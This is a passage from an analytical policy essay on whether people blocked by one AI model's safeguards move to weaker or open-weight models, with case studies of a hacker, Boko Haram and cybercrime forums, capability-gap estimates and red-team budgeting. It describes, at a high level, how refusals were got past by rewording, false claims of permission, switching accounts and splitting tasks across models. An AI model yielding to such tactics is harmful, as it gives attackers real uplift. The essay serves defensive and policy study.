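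Attackers who switch AI models also avoid some other obstacles that offenders face when they move. Street dealers who move may end up on a rival's territory, but no rival keeps newcomers away from a language model. Burglars learn mostly from practice and from people they know, while one post can spread a jailbreak to thousands of strangers. Some obstacles remain. Hosted models may require payment or proof of identity, and running a large open-weight model takes suitable hardware and some technical skill.

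Diffusion of benefits seems possible for some AI safeguards but not others. The children on the English buses couldn't tell which cameras were real, but an attacker can tell immediately whether a model has refused. One company's refusals are therefore unlikely to discourage anyone from trying the next model. Account monitoring is less visible, so someone who has lost an account with one developer may not know which others are watching, and may be more careful everywhere.

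The reviews also deal mostly with common crimes, where a measure that stops most offenders succeeds even if some move. This reasoning applies less well to biological weapons, because there may be only a handful of capable attackers, and one who switches successfully could do more damage than the safeguard prevented. An average over hundreds of burglary and car-crime projects is very weak evidence about how such an attacker would behave.

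Finally, Britain's unlocked cars eventually wore out and were scrapped, so partial protection became nearly complete. Downloaded model weights don't wear out, and although they fall behind newer models, a model good enough to write convincing scam messages in 2026 will still be good enough in 2036 unless victims or their banks have become harder to fool.

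## Evidence that AI misusers switch models or change aims

A company that refuses a request or closes an account rarely learns what the person does next. The person may take the same plan to another company's model, or use AI for a different kind of harm. A few documented cases bear on whether people switch models, but most are ambiguous. There is little evidence on whether they turn to a different harm, beyond arguments about what different attackers want.

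A convincing case for displacement would include a refusal or a ban, then a move to another model for the same purpose, and some sign of how well the replacement worked. Showing that someone used several models isn't enough, because many law-abiding people do the same for reasons of price, quality or habit.

### A hacker with several models

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up models from seven developers. The researchers could see an unusual amount because the hacker's AI agent had started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed settings, command history and session logs on the open internet.

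| Tool | What Unit 42 found |
|---|---|
| Hermes Agent, running on DeepSeek | Detailed logs of an autonomous attack session |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Ten entries in three sessions: connection tests, model checks and one installation request |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Signs of use in folders of attack code, but no chat logs |
| Qwen Code, set up with several Chinese models | Two sessions |

Hermes Agent is an open-source program that lets a model run commands and work through long tasks. Unit 42 infers that the American companies' controls "likely limited" how useful their models were for autonomous attacks, and that this likely led the hacker to DeepSeek, which had fewer safeguards.

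The best support for that inference comes from OpenAI, which told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. When the attempts continued, OpenAI disabled an account it believes belonged to this campaign, before Unit 42 had shared any findings. This is close to a documented case of a blocked attacker using another model, but Unit 42 doesn't say whether the refusals came before or after the hacker settled on DeepSeek.

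For Claude there is no sign of a refusal at all. The ten entries look like someone checking that the connection works.

Convenience could also explain the choice. The hacker, based in Zhuhai, China, connected to DeepSeek directly but reached Claude and Codex through a third-party proxy. A separate tool the hacker maintained to collect news about software flaws also ran on DeepSeek. Safeguards may well have mattered, but the files don't show how much, because access and familiarity could have led to the same choice.

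The autonomous attacks failed. DeepSeek first found 84 systems running one product, only one of them vulnerable, and couldn't get into it. It then checked about 40 systems running another product and found three with vulnerable versions, but couldn't get into those either. Unit 42 considers this a narrow escape, because weaker settings on the targets would have let the attacks through. The confirmed successes came from campaigns the hacker ran by hand, which took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

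Unit 42 reports an overlap between the folders Codex could work in and the campaigns that succeeded, but it could not verify that Codex contributed. If it did, the better-protected model helped with the successful campaigns, while the permissive one achieved nothing. Either way, the case is weak evidence that switching models made up for the refusals.

### How Boko Haram responded to refusals

Also in July 2026, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published a study of AI use by Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeastern Nigeria. It draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Both main factions had set up AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms with help from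 Islamic State contacts abroad. Lower-ranking fighters generally had to pass their questions to a commander or one of these units.

The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning. Former members said that trained users responded by rewording the request, giving a false reason for it, asking their outside trainers for help, or changing accounts if one was blocked or had become risky. Only ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that operatives also turned to different models, mixing tools so that if one refused, another might still answer.

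None of these accounts gives frequencies, so switching models could have been routine or rare. A unit that already had several subscriptions could have switched easily, but much of what the interviewees described happened within a single platform. A developer can therefore do a lot against a group like this without help from its competitors, by making reworded requests fail and recognising banned users who return with new accounts.

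The evidence consists of interviewees' memories, with no chat logs to check them against. Some interviewees may have known the tools mainly through answers passed down the chain of command, and could easily misremember which chatbot gave which answer. It is also unclear how old the memories are. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews mostly to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The later dates fit better with *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), which reports use as recently as mid-2025.

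Most of the AI use dates from 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their layered defences. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since then, and Juelich did not test whether the old workarounds still succeed. She also did not measure how much AI helped. Former members credited it with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but Juelich doesn't claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI.

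Juelich told the Washington Examiner that one provider's strong safeguards don't make society safer if other providers don't care: "We are only as strong as the weakest one." That fairly describes the options of a trained group with accounts across providers, but her interviews don't show that the group relied on the weakest model. Its members named Claude and ChatGPT alongside Grok and DeepSeek.

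### What criminals discuss on forums

Forum posts provide evidence about ordinary criminals without relying on a dramatic case. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 AI-related threads started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 in detail and later added a smaller sample running to July 2026.

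Most of the AI use they found involved mainstream products. Chatbots advertised as built for crime attracted a lot of excitement, but very few people reported success with them. The apparent developers of one such product wrote in 2024 that anyone could get the same results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. There are also fewer alternatives than brands. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier research on 212 jailbreaking services that ran on only eight underlying services.

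The forums contain signs that users switched models. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Discussion then shifted to open-weight models run offline, where known jailbreaks keep working. Many users also considered DeepSeek less guarded than its American rivals. This looks like displacement, though the offline models were slower and less capable and needed expensive hardware.

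In early 2026, by contrast, forum members took up Claude, a stricter model, for programming in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate developers did. They cared more about good code than about how permissive the model was. They mostly used it for generic code that an illegal business needs as much as a legal one, so few of their requests were likely to be refused.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied a smaller set of 163 conversations from January to July 2025, which included some from invitation-only forums. Sixty-one of these named a legal AI product:

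| Product | Share of the 61 conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.9% |
| Claude | 19.7% |
| Grok | 18.0% |
| Llama | 9.8% |
| Gemini | 9.8% |

Participants praised DeepSeek and Grok for refusing less and often described Claude as hard to jailbreak. They also valued locally run models for privacy, but complained that these couldn't match commercial ones. Mentions don't measure use, since a complaint about refusals counts as much as a recommendation. Still, ChatGPT's lead makes it unlikely that participants had switched en masse to more permissive models. DeepSeek came second, ranking well above where it does among legitimate technology workers, which suggests that some participants chose it for its weaker limits.

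Distrust also slows switching. Experienced participants suspected that criminal AI services were scams, police traps or a way for the seller to steal their data. They also distrusted mainstream providers, believing that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police. One advised others to hide incriminating details by writing every prompt as if sitting in an investigator's office, but did not tell them to stop.

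Someone who loses an account may buy another. Dupont and colleagues reproduce a post in which a seller offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. If replacements are that cheap, many banned users have no reason to learn a new model.

Other misusers may have little to replace if a model refuses them. Hughes and colleagues found that AI mainly saved time for people who could already program. Novices got little from it and could go on using the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums, so refusing them prevents little harm.

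Hughes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that safeguards reduce misuse at scale by adding effort and cost, even when people can get around them. Their most persuasive example involves sexualised images rather than hacking. In 2023 a forum seller charged a dollar for each fake nude image of a real woman. In early 2026 an update to Grok let any user of a mainstream platform make sexualised images of real people, and widespread abuse followed. The update should have made little difference if everyone refused by other models was already using the paid services. The surge suggests that many people who hadn't looked for a specialist tool would make such images with one they already had. However, there are no before-and-after counts, and the update may also have given people the idea.

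### Using two models together

An attacker can use a weaker model alongside a well-protected one instead of switching to it entirely. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt demonstrated this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) by splitting harmful tasks between two models. A capable model with strong safeguards got the parts that were difficult but looked harmless, and a weaker model with poorer safeguards got the parts that were easy but plainly harmful. In some experiments, a person divided the task. In others, the weaker model wrote harmless-looking questions for the stronger one and then used the answers. The pair succeeded much more often than either model alone.

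A pupil could get around the restrictions on a school's homework chatbot in a similar way. The pupil could use an old, unrestricted chatbot to turn an exam question into practice questions, have the school's chatbot solve those, and give the solutions to the old chatbot to help it answer the exam question. The school's chatbot would have followed its instructions throughout.

There is now limited evidence that attackers combine models outside the laboratory. Hughes and colleagues reproduce a forum post from the second quarter of 2026 that describes using two companies' models in one exchange to get past one model's refusals. In an October 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned Chinese-language accounts whose users had sought help with phishing and malware and asked ChatGPT what more they could automate with DeepSeek. The same report describes a Russian influence operation that used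 ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. In November 2025, Google reported that Russian state hackers had built malware that queries Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model.

None of these threat-report cases includes a refusal that sent the attacker to the second model. The influence operation used a video tool, probably because it needed one. Anthropic's 2025 report on state-sponsored espionage describes a different combination, in which Claude coordinated ordinary open-source hacking tools. Dupont and colleagues note that Claude's false statements hindered the attackers.

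Dividing a task into smaller requests also has limits. In the UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests, this produced more answers but little practical help. Dividing probably works best when a task has a hard part that looks innocent, as programming tasks often do.

Combined misuse makes it hard to judge a safeguard by its effect on traffic. The attacker keeps using the protected model but sends it only acceptable requests, so the developer sees fewer harmful requests and may conclude that the attacker has left or given up.

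### Turning to another kind of harm

Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argues that different kinds of harm attract different attackers. If he is right, an attacker blocked from one kind of harm won't switch to another, and a developer can judge the safeguards for each kind by how well they stop the people who seek it.

The argument is convincing for domains that are far apart. The forum members in the two studies mostly wanted money or standing among other hackers. Neither study describes any of them as interested in pathogens, though neither examined this.

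It is less convincing among ordinary crimes. The same forums host hacking, fraud, fake accounts and sexual harassment, so someone who wants to switch from one to another can easily find tools and advice. Hughes and colleagues describe people who made money by posing as women in sexual chats and were losing customers to AI companions and to subscription sites with real performers. Some began selling automation services to the agencies that manage those performers. In another thread, forum members mentioned low-paid manual work that supplemented their income from fraud.

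Market pressure caused these moves, not a safeguard, though the switch to selling automation is the kind of short step criminologists would expect of blocked offenders. The hacker Unit 42 described changed even less. When the first product was too hard to break into, the AI agent looked for another with a known flaw, but the aim was still to break into computers.

Boko Haram is a harder case for Gleave's argument. Its factions used AI for explosives, drones, battlefield tactics and logistics, so one organisation was the attacker in several domains that developers test separately. HSToday reports that some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI remained conventional. A group like this could plausibly move between explosives and chemical or biological weapons if one looked easier.

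People who are open to such weapons may still not switch to them, and the published accounts of Juelich's study don't describe anyone who took up one kind of weapon because a chatbot had refused to help with another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also gives a reason for restraint. Terrorist groups with close local ties depend on local people for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and could lose that support through indiscriminate mass killing. It is uncertain how far this restrains Boko Haram, since conflict involving the insurgency has already killed about 43,000 people. Even a willing group would face material and organisational obstacles.

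The consequences depend on the direction of the move. If a strong filter stopped such a group from developing a biological weapon, its easiest fallback would be the conventional attacks it already carries out, which would probably do far less damage. A chemical weapon would be a closer substitute, as it was for Aum Shinrikyo. Better safeguards on explosives seem much less likely to push a group towards biological weapons, because biological weapons are harder to develop and AI developers guard against them more heavily.

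In planning, it seems reasonable to ignore the possibility of attackers moving between fraud and biological weapons, to expect some to move between fraud and other cybercrime, and to take seriously the possibility of groups with broad violent aims switching from one type of weapon to another. These are judgements about attackers' motives and skills. Nobody has yet documented an attacker who switched from one kind of harm to another because an AI model refused.

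### Why the record is biased

Hardly anyone can see when AI misusers change aims, so the absence of documented cases isn't strong evidence that they don't. Many switches between models are also hard to observe.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a company bans 100 attackers. Forty give up, 40 move to other hosted models, and 20 download an open-weight model. The company sees only that 100 accounts have gone quiet, so it can't tell how many attackers gave up and how many switched models. The other companies gain 40 users among millions and have no sign that a competitor banned them. The remaining 20 run the model on their own computers, so no AI company sees their prompts.

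Reports from providers therefore overrepresent people who stay on large hosted platforms and get caught, which may be part of why most misusers seem to prefer mainstream tools. Forum studies avoid this problem but have other gaps. Hughes and colleagues cover only forums that anyone can join, and acknowledge that closed groups may behave differently. Dupont and colleagues warn that skilled criminals may keep their best methods private and that some posters are probably undercover analysts.

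Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were giving criminals large gains, a market in tools and guides would probably have appeared on the forums by now. This argument is good for methods people want to sell, but weaker for a small group that has found a useful local model and has no reason to tell anyone.

Other biases exaggerate switching. An attacker who uses five models makes a better story than one who gives up after a refusal. Security companies also profit from alarm, and Hughes and colleagues caution that these companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Unit 42's report includes advertisements for its parent company's products. People deterred by a safeguard leave almost no trace, so the published cases can show that switching is possible, but we can't use them to estimate what share of blocked attackers switch.

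Combining records helps to some extent. Unit 42 had the hacker's files and OpenAI had the account history, and neither alone could have established both the refusals and the use of DeepSeek. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that company data, classified intelligence and interviews like Juelich's are held in different places. She proposes a centre where government officials and company representatives could combine them. The centre could trace some people from one hosted model to the next. To trace the use of a model running on someone's own computer, it would still need an informant, a seized machine or another case of an agent opening the wrong folder.

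## What one developer's strong safeguard is worth while weaker models exist

A company's safeguard is worth something, but it is hard to say how much. The replacement a refused attacker finds is often worse, at least for a while, and some people never look for one. The safeguard protects nobody if the attacker finds a replacement that helps just as much.

### The argument that it achieves little

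*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools allow. If people can get the same dangerous answers elsewhere, a model that gives them adds little risk, so a filter that blocks them removes little risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that defences against misuse should mostly sit where attackers use a model's output. Their main example is phishing. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the harmful part on a linked web page that is not in the model's input. A model would have to stop writing emails altogether to guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email. A better filter on one model covers only that model, while a better email scanner works against messages from every model, including models people have already downloaded.

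Combined with marginal risk, this is a serious argument for spending the money elsewhere, though it is more convincing for some harms than others. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are physical, such as obtaining materials and growing cells. That is a reason to guard those steps as well, but once a pathogen is released, no defense as cheap as an email scanner can protect the public. They also cite an analysis they contributed to, which found a low marginal risk from open models that detect software vulnerabilities, but it predates the hacking abilities of 2026 models.

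Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. He told the models that he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past every flag by using milder wording. Uren thinks this hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on the user's own machine, and calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle".

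The case is better evidence that those safeguards were weak than that strong ones are pointless. Both models came out before Anthropic introduced its cyber filters in April 2026, and the hacker could get past every refusal he met by rewording his request. Nobody knows whether he would have set up a local model if rewording had failed.

### What an attacker gives up by switching

The best-protected models are often also the most capable, so an attacker who switches to a less protected one can lose capability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in months. In mid-2026, leading open-weight models performed like closed models (those available only through their developers) from 4 to 7 months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

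The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far in them as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer of these tests.

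A gap in months doesn't show how much capability the attacker loses. AISI also estimates the length of hacking task, in expert working time, that leading models can complete 80% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. If open-weight models follow the same path *L* months later, the tasks they can handle are shorter by a factor of

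2^(−L/4.7)

This gives 0.55 for a four-month gap and 0.36 for a seven-month gap. An attacker who switched from a model that could handle 10-hour tasks would be limited to tasks of roughly 3.6 to 5.5 hours. The conversion is rough, and newer closed models have exceeded the trend. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar ratio for general tasks, with closed models able to handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can.

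An attacker loses little by switching to a weaker model if the hacking is routine enough for both models to do, and switching may even save money. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

The gap is larger on harder tasks. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the British institute and its American counterpart, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), also tested whether models could exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading US models ran code of their choice, the most severe outcome, in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, never did. But Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated network attack in one of its 10 attempts, compared with six and seven out of 10 for the two best closed models. A one-in-10 success rate might be enough for an attacker who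 can easily retry. The testers had also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so an attacker who has to jailbreak those models first may get less help from them than these scores suggest.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, narrowed the gap by some measures. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 further behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less reliably. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios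 at least once, though this was the firm's best result for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

General rankings are a poor substitute for tests of a particular harm. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the closed frontier in overall capability when Moonshot published its weights, and that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind. Yet Kimi K3 was far behind at exploiting software. GLM-5.2, by contrast, is relatively stronger in cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches its cyber skills to a model from February 2026 but its overall skills to one from December 2025.

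The Decoder suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. If so, strong cyber safeguards could have a second benefit, because answers that a filter blocks can't be used to train a less protected model.

### What a few months are worth

An *adaptation buffer* is the time between when a capability appears in well-protected models and when it becomes widely available without protection. Its value depends on what defenders do with that time.

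Suppose one well-protected model gains a new hacking ability that would lead to 10 successful attacks a month if anyone could use it freely. The safeguards stop eight of those attacks each month until an unprotected model with the same ability comes out. After that, every blocked attacker uses the unprotected model, and the safeguards prevent no more attacks. The table counts attacks over two years. In one version, potential victims never improve their defences. In the other, they finish repairs after six months, which cuts attacks from 10 a month to two.

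| Delay before the unprotected model | Prevented without repairs, out of 240 | Prevented with repairs, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32 (13%) | 32 (33%) |
| 7 months | 56 (23%) | 50 (52%) |
| 10 months | 80 (33%) | 54 (57%) |

Without repairs, each month of delay prevents eight attacks. With repairs, the months before they are finished matter most. Shortening the delay from ten months to seven allows about five more attacks, but going from seven to four allows about 18 more. If real repairs take about half a year, the narrowing that AISI measured is a serious loss.

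The example also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Repairs alone prevent 144 attacks, far more than the safeguards do in any row. But repairs take time, and the safeguards prevent many of the attacks that would otherwise happen before the repairs are finished.

Defenders get this benefit only if they can use the new ability early. Anthropic gave trusted organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the flaws still have to be fixed, and Just Security notes that organisations have for years taken weeks to months to install a patch after its release. A four-month buffer could easily run out before everyone has installed the patches.

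The delay also ends once an equally capable model with weak safeguards is available, and that model may well be a hosted one. In July 2026, FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards on two of the four leading hosted models. If either was good enough for an attacker's purpose, that attacker had no reason to wait for an open-weight model.

There is no buffer left for some harms, such as scam messages, because downloadable models already write them well. AISI's tests cover only hacking, so its estimate doesn't show how long the buffer is for biological weapons. If vaccines and other defences take longer to prepare than software patches, that buffer would have to be much longer to be equally useful.

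The example counts only one buffer, but the benefit can continue because capabilities keep improving. If developers protect each new generation equally well, attackers who depend on open-weight models remain several months behind.

### Attackers who are caught or give up

The example assumes that every blocked attacker eventually switches. Suppose instead that one in five never does. With a four-month delay and no repairs, the safeguards then stop another 0.2 × 8 × 20 = 32 attacks over the remaining 20 months, as many as the delay prevented. Published cases of AI misuse don't show how many blocked attackers give up, but those who do probably include more novices than professionals.

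Police action against criminal services gives some idea of how professional criminals respond to being blocked. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international effort that has taken down many services for spreading malicious software. One called Bumblebee reappeared within five months, and another within three. When police disrupted some services, customers moved to a program called Rhadamanthys, which police later took down too. The security company Proofpoint found that the criminals still had to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods around each replacement, and that some sellers became more suspicious of new buyers. So most of these criminals probably stayed in business, but with more difficulty. Changing AI models is usually easier than replacing a malware supplier, so a refusal would hinder them less.

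A hosted provider can also use an account's history to identify and ban an attacker, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a notable advantage of closed models. The hacker in Addis Ababa left a record of more than 1,000 sessions. Fear of suspension or prosecution may deter other attackers.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a refused attacker as racing to find a weak model before they lose patience or attract the attention of security staff. Each additional well-protected model makes the search longer, but an attacker who already knows which model is weakest hardly has to search.

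### Why a developer may not bother

A strict developer pays for most of the protection but gets only a small part of the benefit. Its customers also accept more restrictions and less privacy. For example, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns businesses that Anthropic keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. A company with confidential data, or a programmer tired of false alarms, can move to a less restrictive model. If enough customers leave, the strict developer loses the revenue that pays for the safeguards.

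Basing decisions on marginal risk can make the problem worse. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and attackers will use either. If one developer strengthens its safeguards, attackers will switch to the other model. Strengthening both would prevent a great deal of harm, but each developer can truthfully say that acting alone would prevent none, so a developer that measures only its own marginal risk has no reason to go first.

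Company frameworks have allowed for this reasoning. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

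The other policies were less detailed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 said that some measures do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that whether Google DeepMind adopted them might depend on what other companies did. Anthropic's May 2025 policy said that the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

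OpenAI's last condition stops it from lowering its standards to the weakest rival's level. But if that rival lowers its standards again, OpenAI may lower its own too, as long as they stay slightly higher. The requirement to judge the overall risk is a better protection, although OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

### Measures that cover more than one model

FAR.AI suggests that governments require the AI systems they buy to meet its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It also suggests that they use the standard to decide which models and domains need the most testing, and refer to it in international talks. Because other developers already use the defences the standard relies on, a company that fails to meet it can't easily argue that doing so is impossible.

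A minimum safeguard standard works well against attackers who pick the easiest hosted model, because it raises that model's protection. It does nothing about harms it doesn't test, and a procurement rule has little influence on a developer that doesn't sell to the government in question. A minimum standard also can't keep a downloaded model safe. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

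Governments could also regulate everyone who hosts a model. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest standards for monitoring and reporting misuse that would apply to hosts of both open and closed models. These standards would cover businesses that rent out access to GLM-5.3, but not someone who runs it at home. Stopping the release of weights would also limit home use of new models, but it wouldn't affect copies already in circulation. Mozilla, which favours open models, reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

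In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so it wouldn't remove the models people can download now.

The remaining possibility is to build a model that never learns the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking material from its training data and practice exercises while keeping general programming. Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to push the limits of hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test on real software flaws:

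| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Much of its hacking skill seems to come from programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Attackers could already use DeepSeek's open-weight model, which scored higher, so Moonshot's release didn't give them anything better than they had. By the standard of marginal risk, the removal worked, even though the released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor.

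Filtering training data may suit biology better, because making a pathogen more dangerous depends more on specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material about biological threats. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text, far more than it usually takes to undo refusal training. But these were small models, and they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. An attacker who has the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, can therefore get around some of the protection without retraining the model.

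## Dividing red-teaming effort among kinds of harm

A developer can leave material out of the training data only while it is building a model. After that, it has to find and repair holes in the model's safeguards, and few people are good at finding them. When these experts spend time on biology, they have less time for fraud. Many red-teaming exercises are also short, which reduces the range of risks testers can cover. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found instructions that gave human testers between 30 minutes and two weeks.

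### From a list of harms to a schedule

A developer could divide the hours as follows:

1. List the harm domains and the likely attackers in each.
2. Estimate the damage from a successful attack, the uplift the model gives, and the number of attackers.
3. Screen every domain with cheap automated tests.
4. Send experts where an hour of their time reduces expected harm the most.
5. Reserve some hours for harms that aren't on the list.
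6. After each fix, retest the domain it was meant for and also the domains nobody changed.

A list of harms to test needs entries more specific than "fraud". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting each area of testing with a hypothesis about who might do what to whom. For fraud, the hypothesis could be that a person without technical skills might use the model to run romance scams. OpenAI staff usually choose the first domains because they see early test results, and outside experts then add to the list or make it more specific.

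The estimates will be rough, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. They are still useful because they are multiplied together. If a model gives no uplift in a domain, the product is zero and the domain needs no expert hours yet, even if it sounds alarming.

Screening with random tests can guide the experts, since FAR.AI's random and expert-built tests ranked the weak points of two models in nearly the same order. But in a well-protected domain, random tests may find nothing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation, which estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the chance is tiny. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of prompts grows, so a small test can forecast the results of a much larger one. When 900 prompts were used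 to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed computing budget on an attacking model that needs little computing per prompt or one that needs more. The forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. They were right 79% of the time when the difference was more than a hundredfold. A developer could compare harm domains in a similar way, although Jones and colleagues didn't try this. The method assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, which won't hold for attackers who adapt to the target model's answers.

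The reserved hours are for testers with open-ended instructions. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Testing only a fixed list of harmful requests would probably have missed that.

Retesting matters because a later update can undo a repair. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Its fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biology, violence and cyber, so it can't show whether fraud protections have become easier to break.

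### Three rules for assigning experts

A severity rule puts all red-teaming hours into the domain where a successful attack would do the most damage. A weakest-domain rule puts them into the domain whose safeguard lets the most attackers through, until another safeguard is equally weak. A marginal-return rule puts each hour where it reduces expected loss the most.

Let Lᵢ(hᵢ) be the expected loss in domain *i* after *hᵢ* hours of work there. If returns diminish, the total loss is lowest when

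−L′ᵢ(hᵢ) = λ for every domain that receives hours

Here λ is the reduction in expected loss from one more hour of red-teaming, and it has to be the same in every funded domain. If an hour in cyber prevented 3 units of loss and an hour in fraud prevented 1, moving an hour from fraud to cyber would prevent 2 more units. In an unfunded domain, even the first hour would prevent no more than λ.

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer who divides mitigation work among kinds of harm, with diminishing returns. In the model, the harm left after *m* units of work is the original harm multiplied by e^(−βm), so each unit removes the same share of what remains. Real red-teaming is less regular, because a tester may find nothing for days and then discover a hole that affects everything.

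### An example with 1,000 hours

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 1,000 expert-hours for four domains:

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Fraud | Planning of violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 4 | 400 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Added chance of success with the model's help | 2% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Damage per success | 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 5% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
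| Expected loss per year | 400 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Hours needed to halve the loss | 200 | 100 | 200 | 50 |

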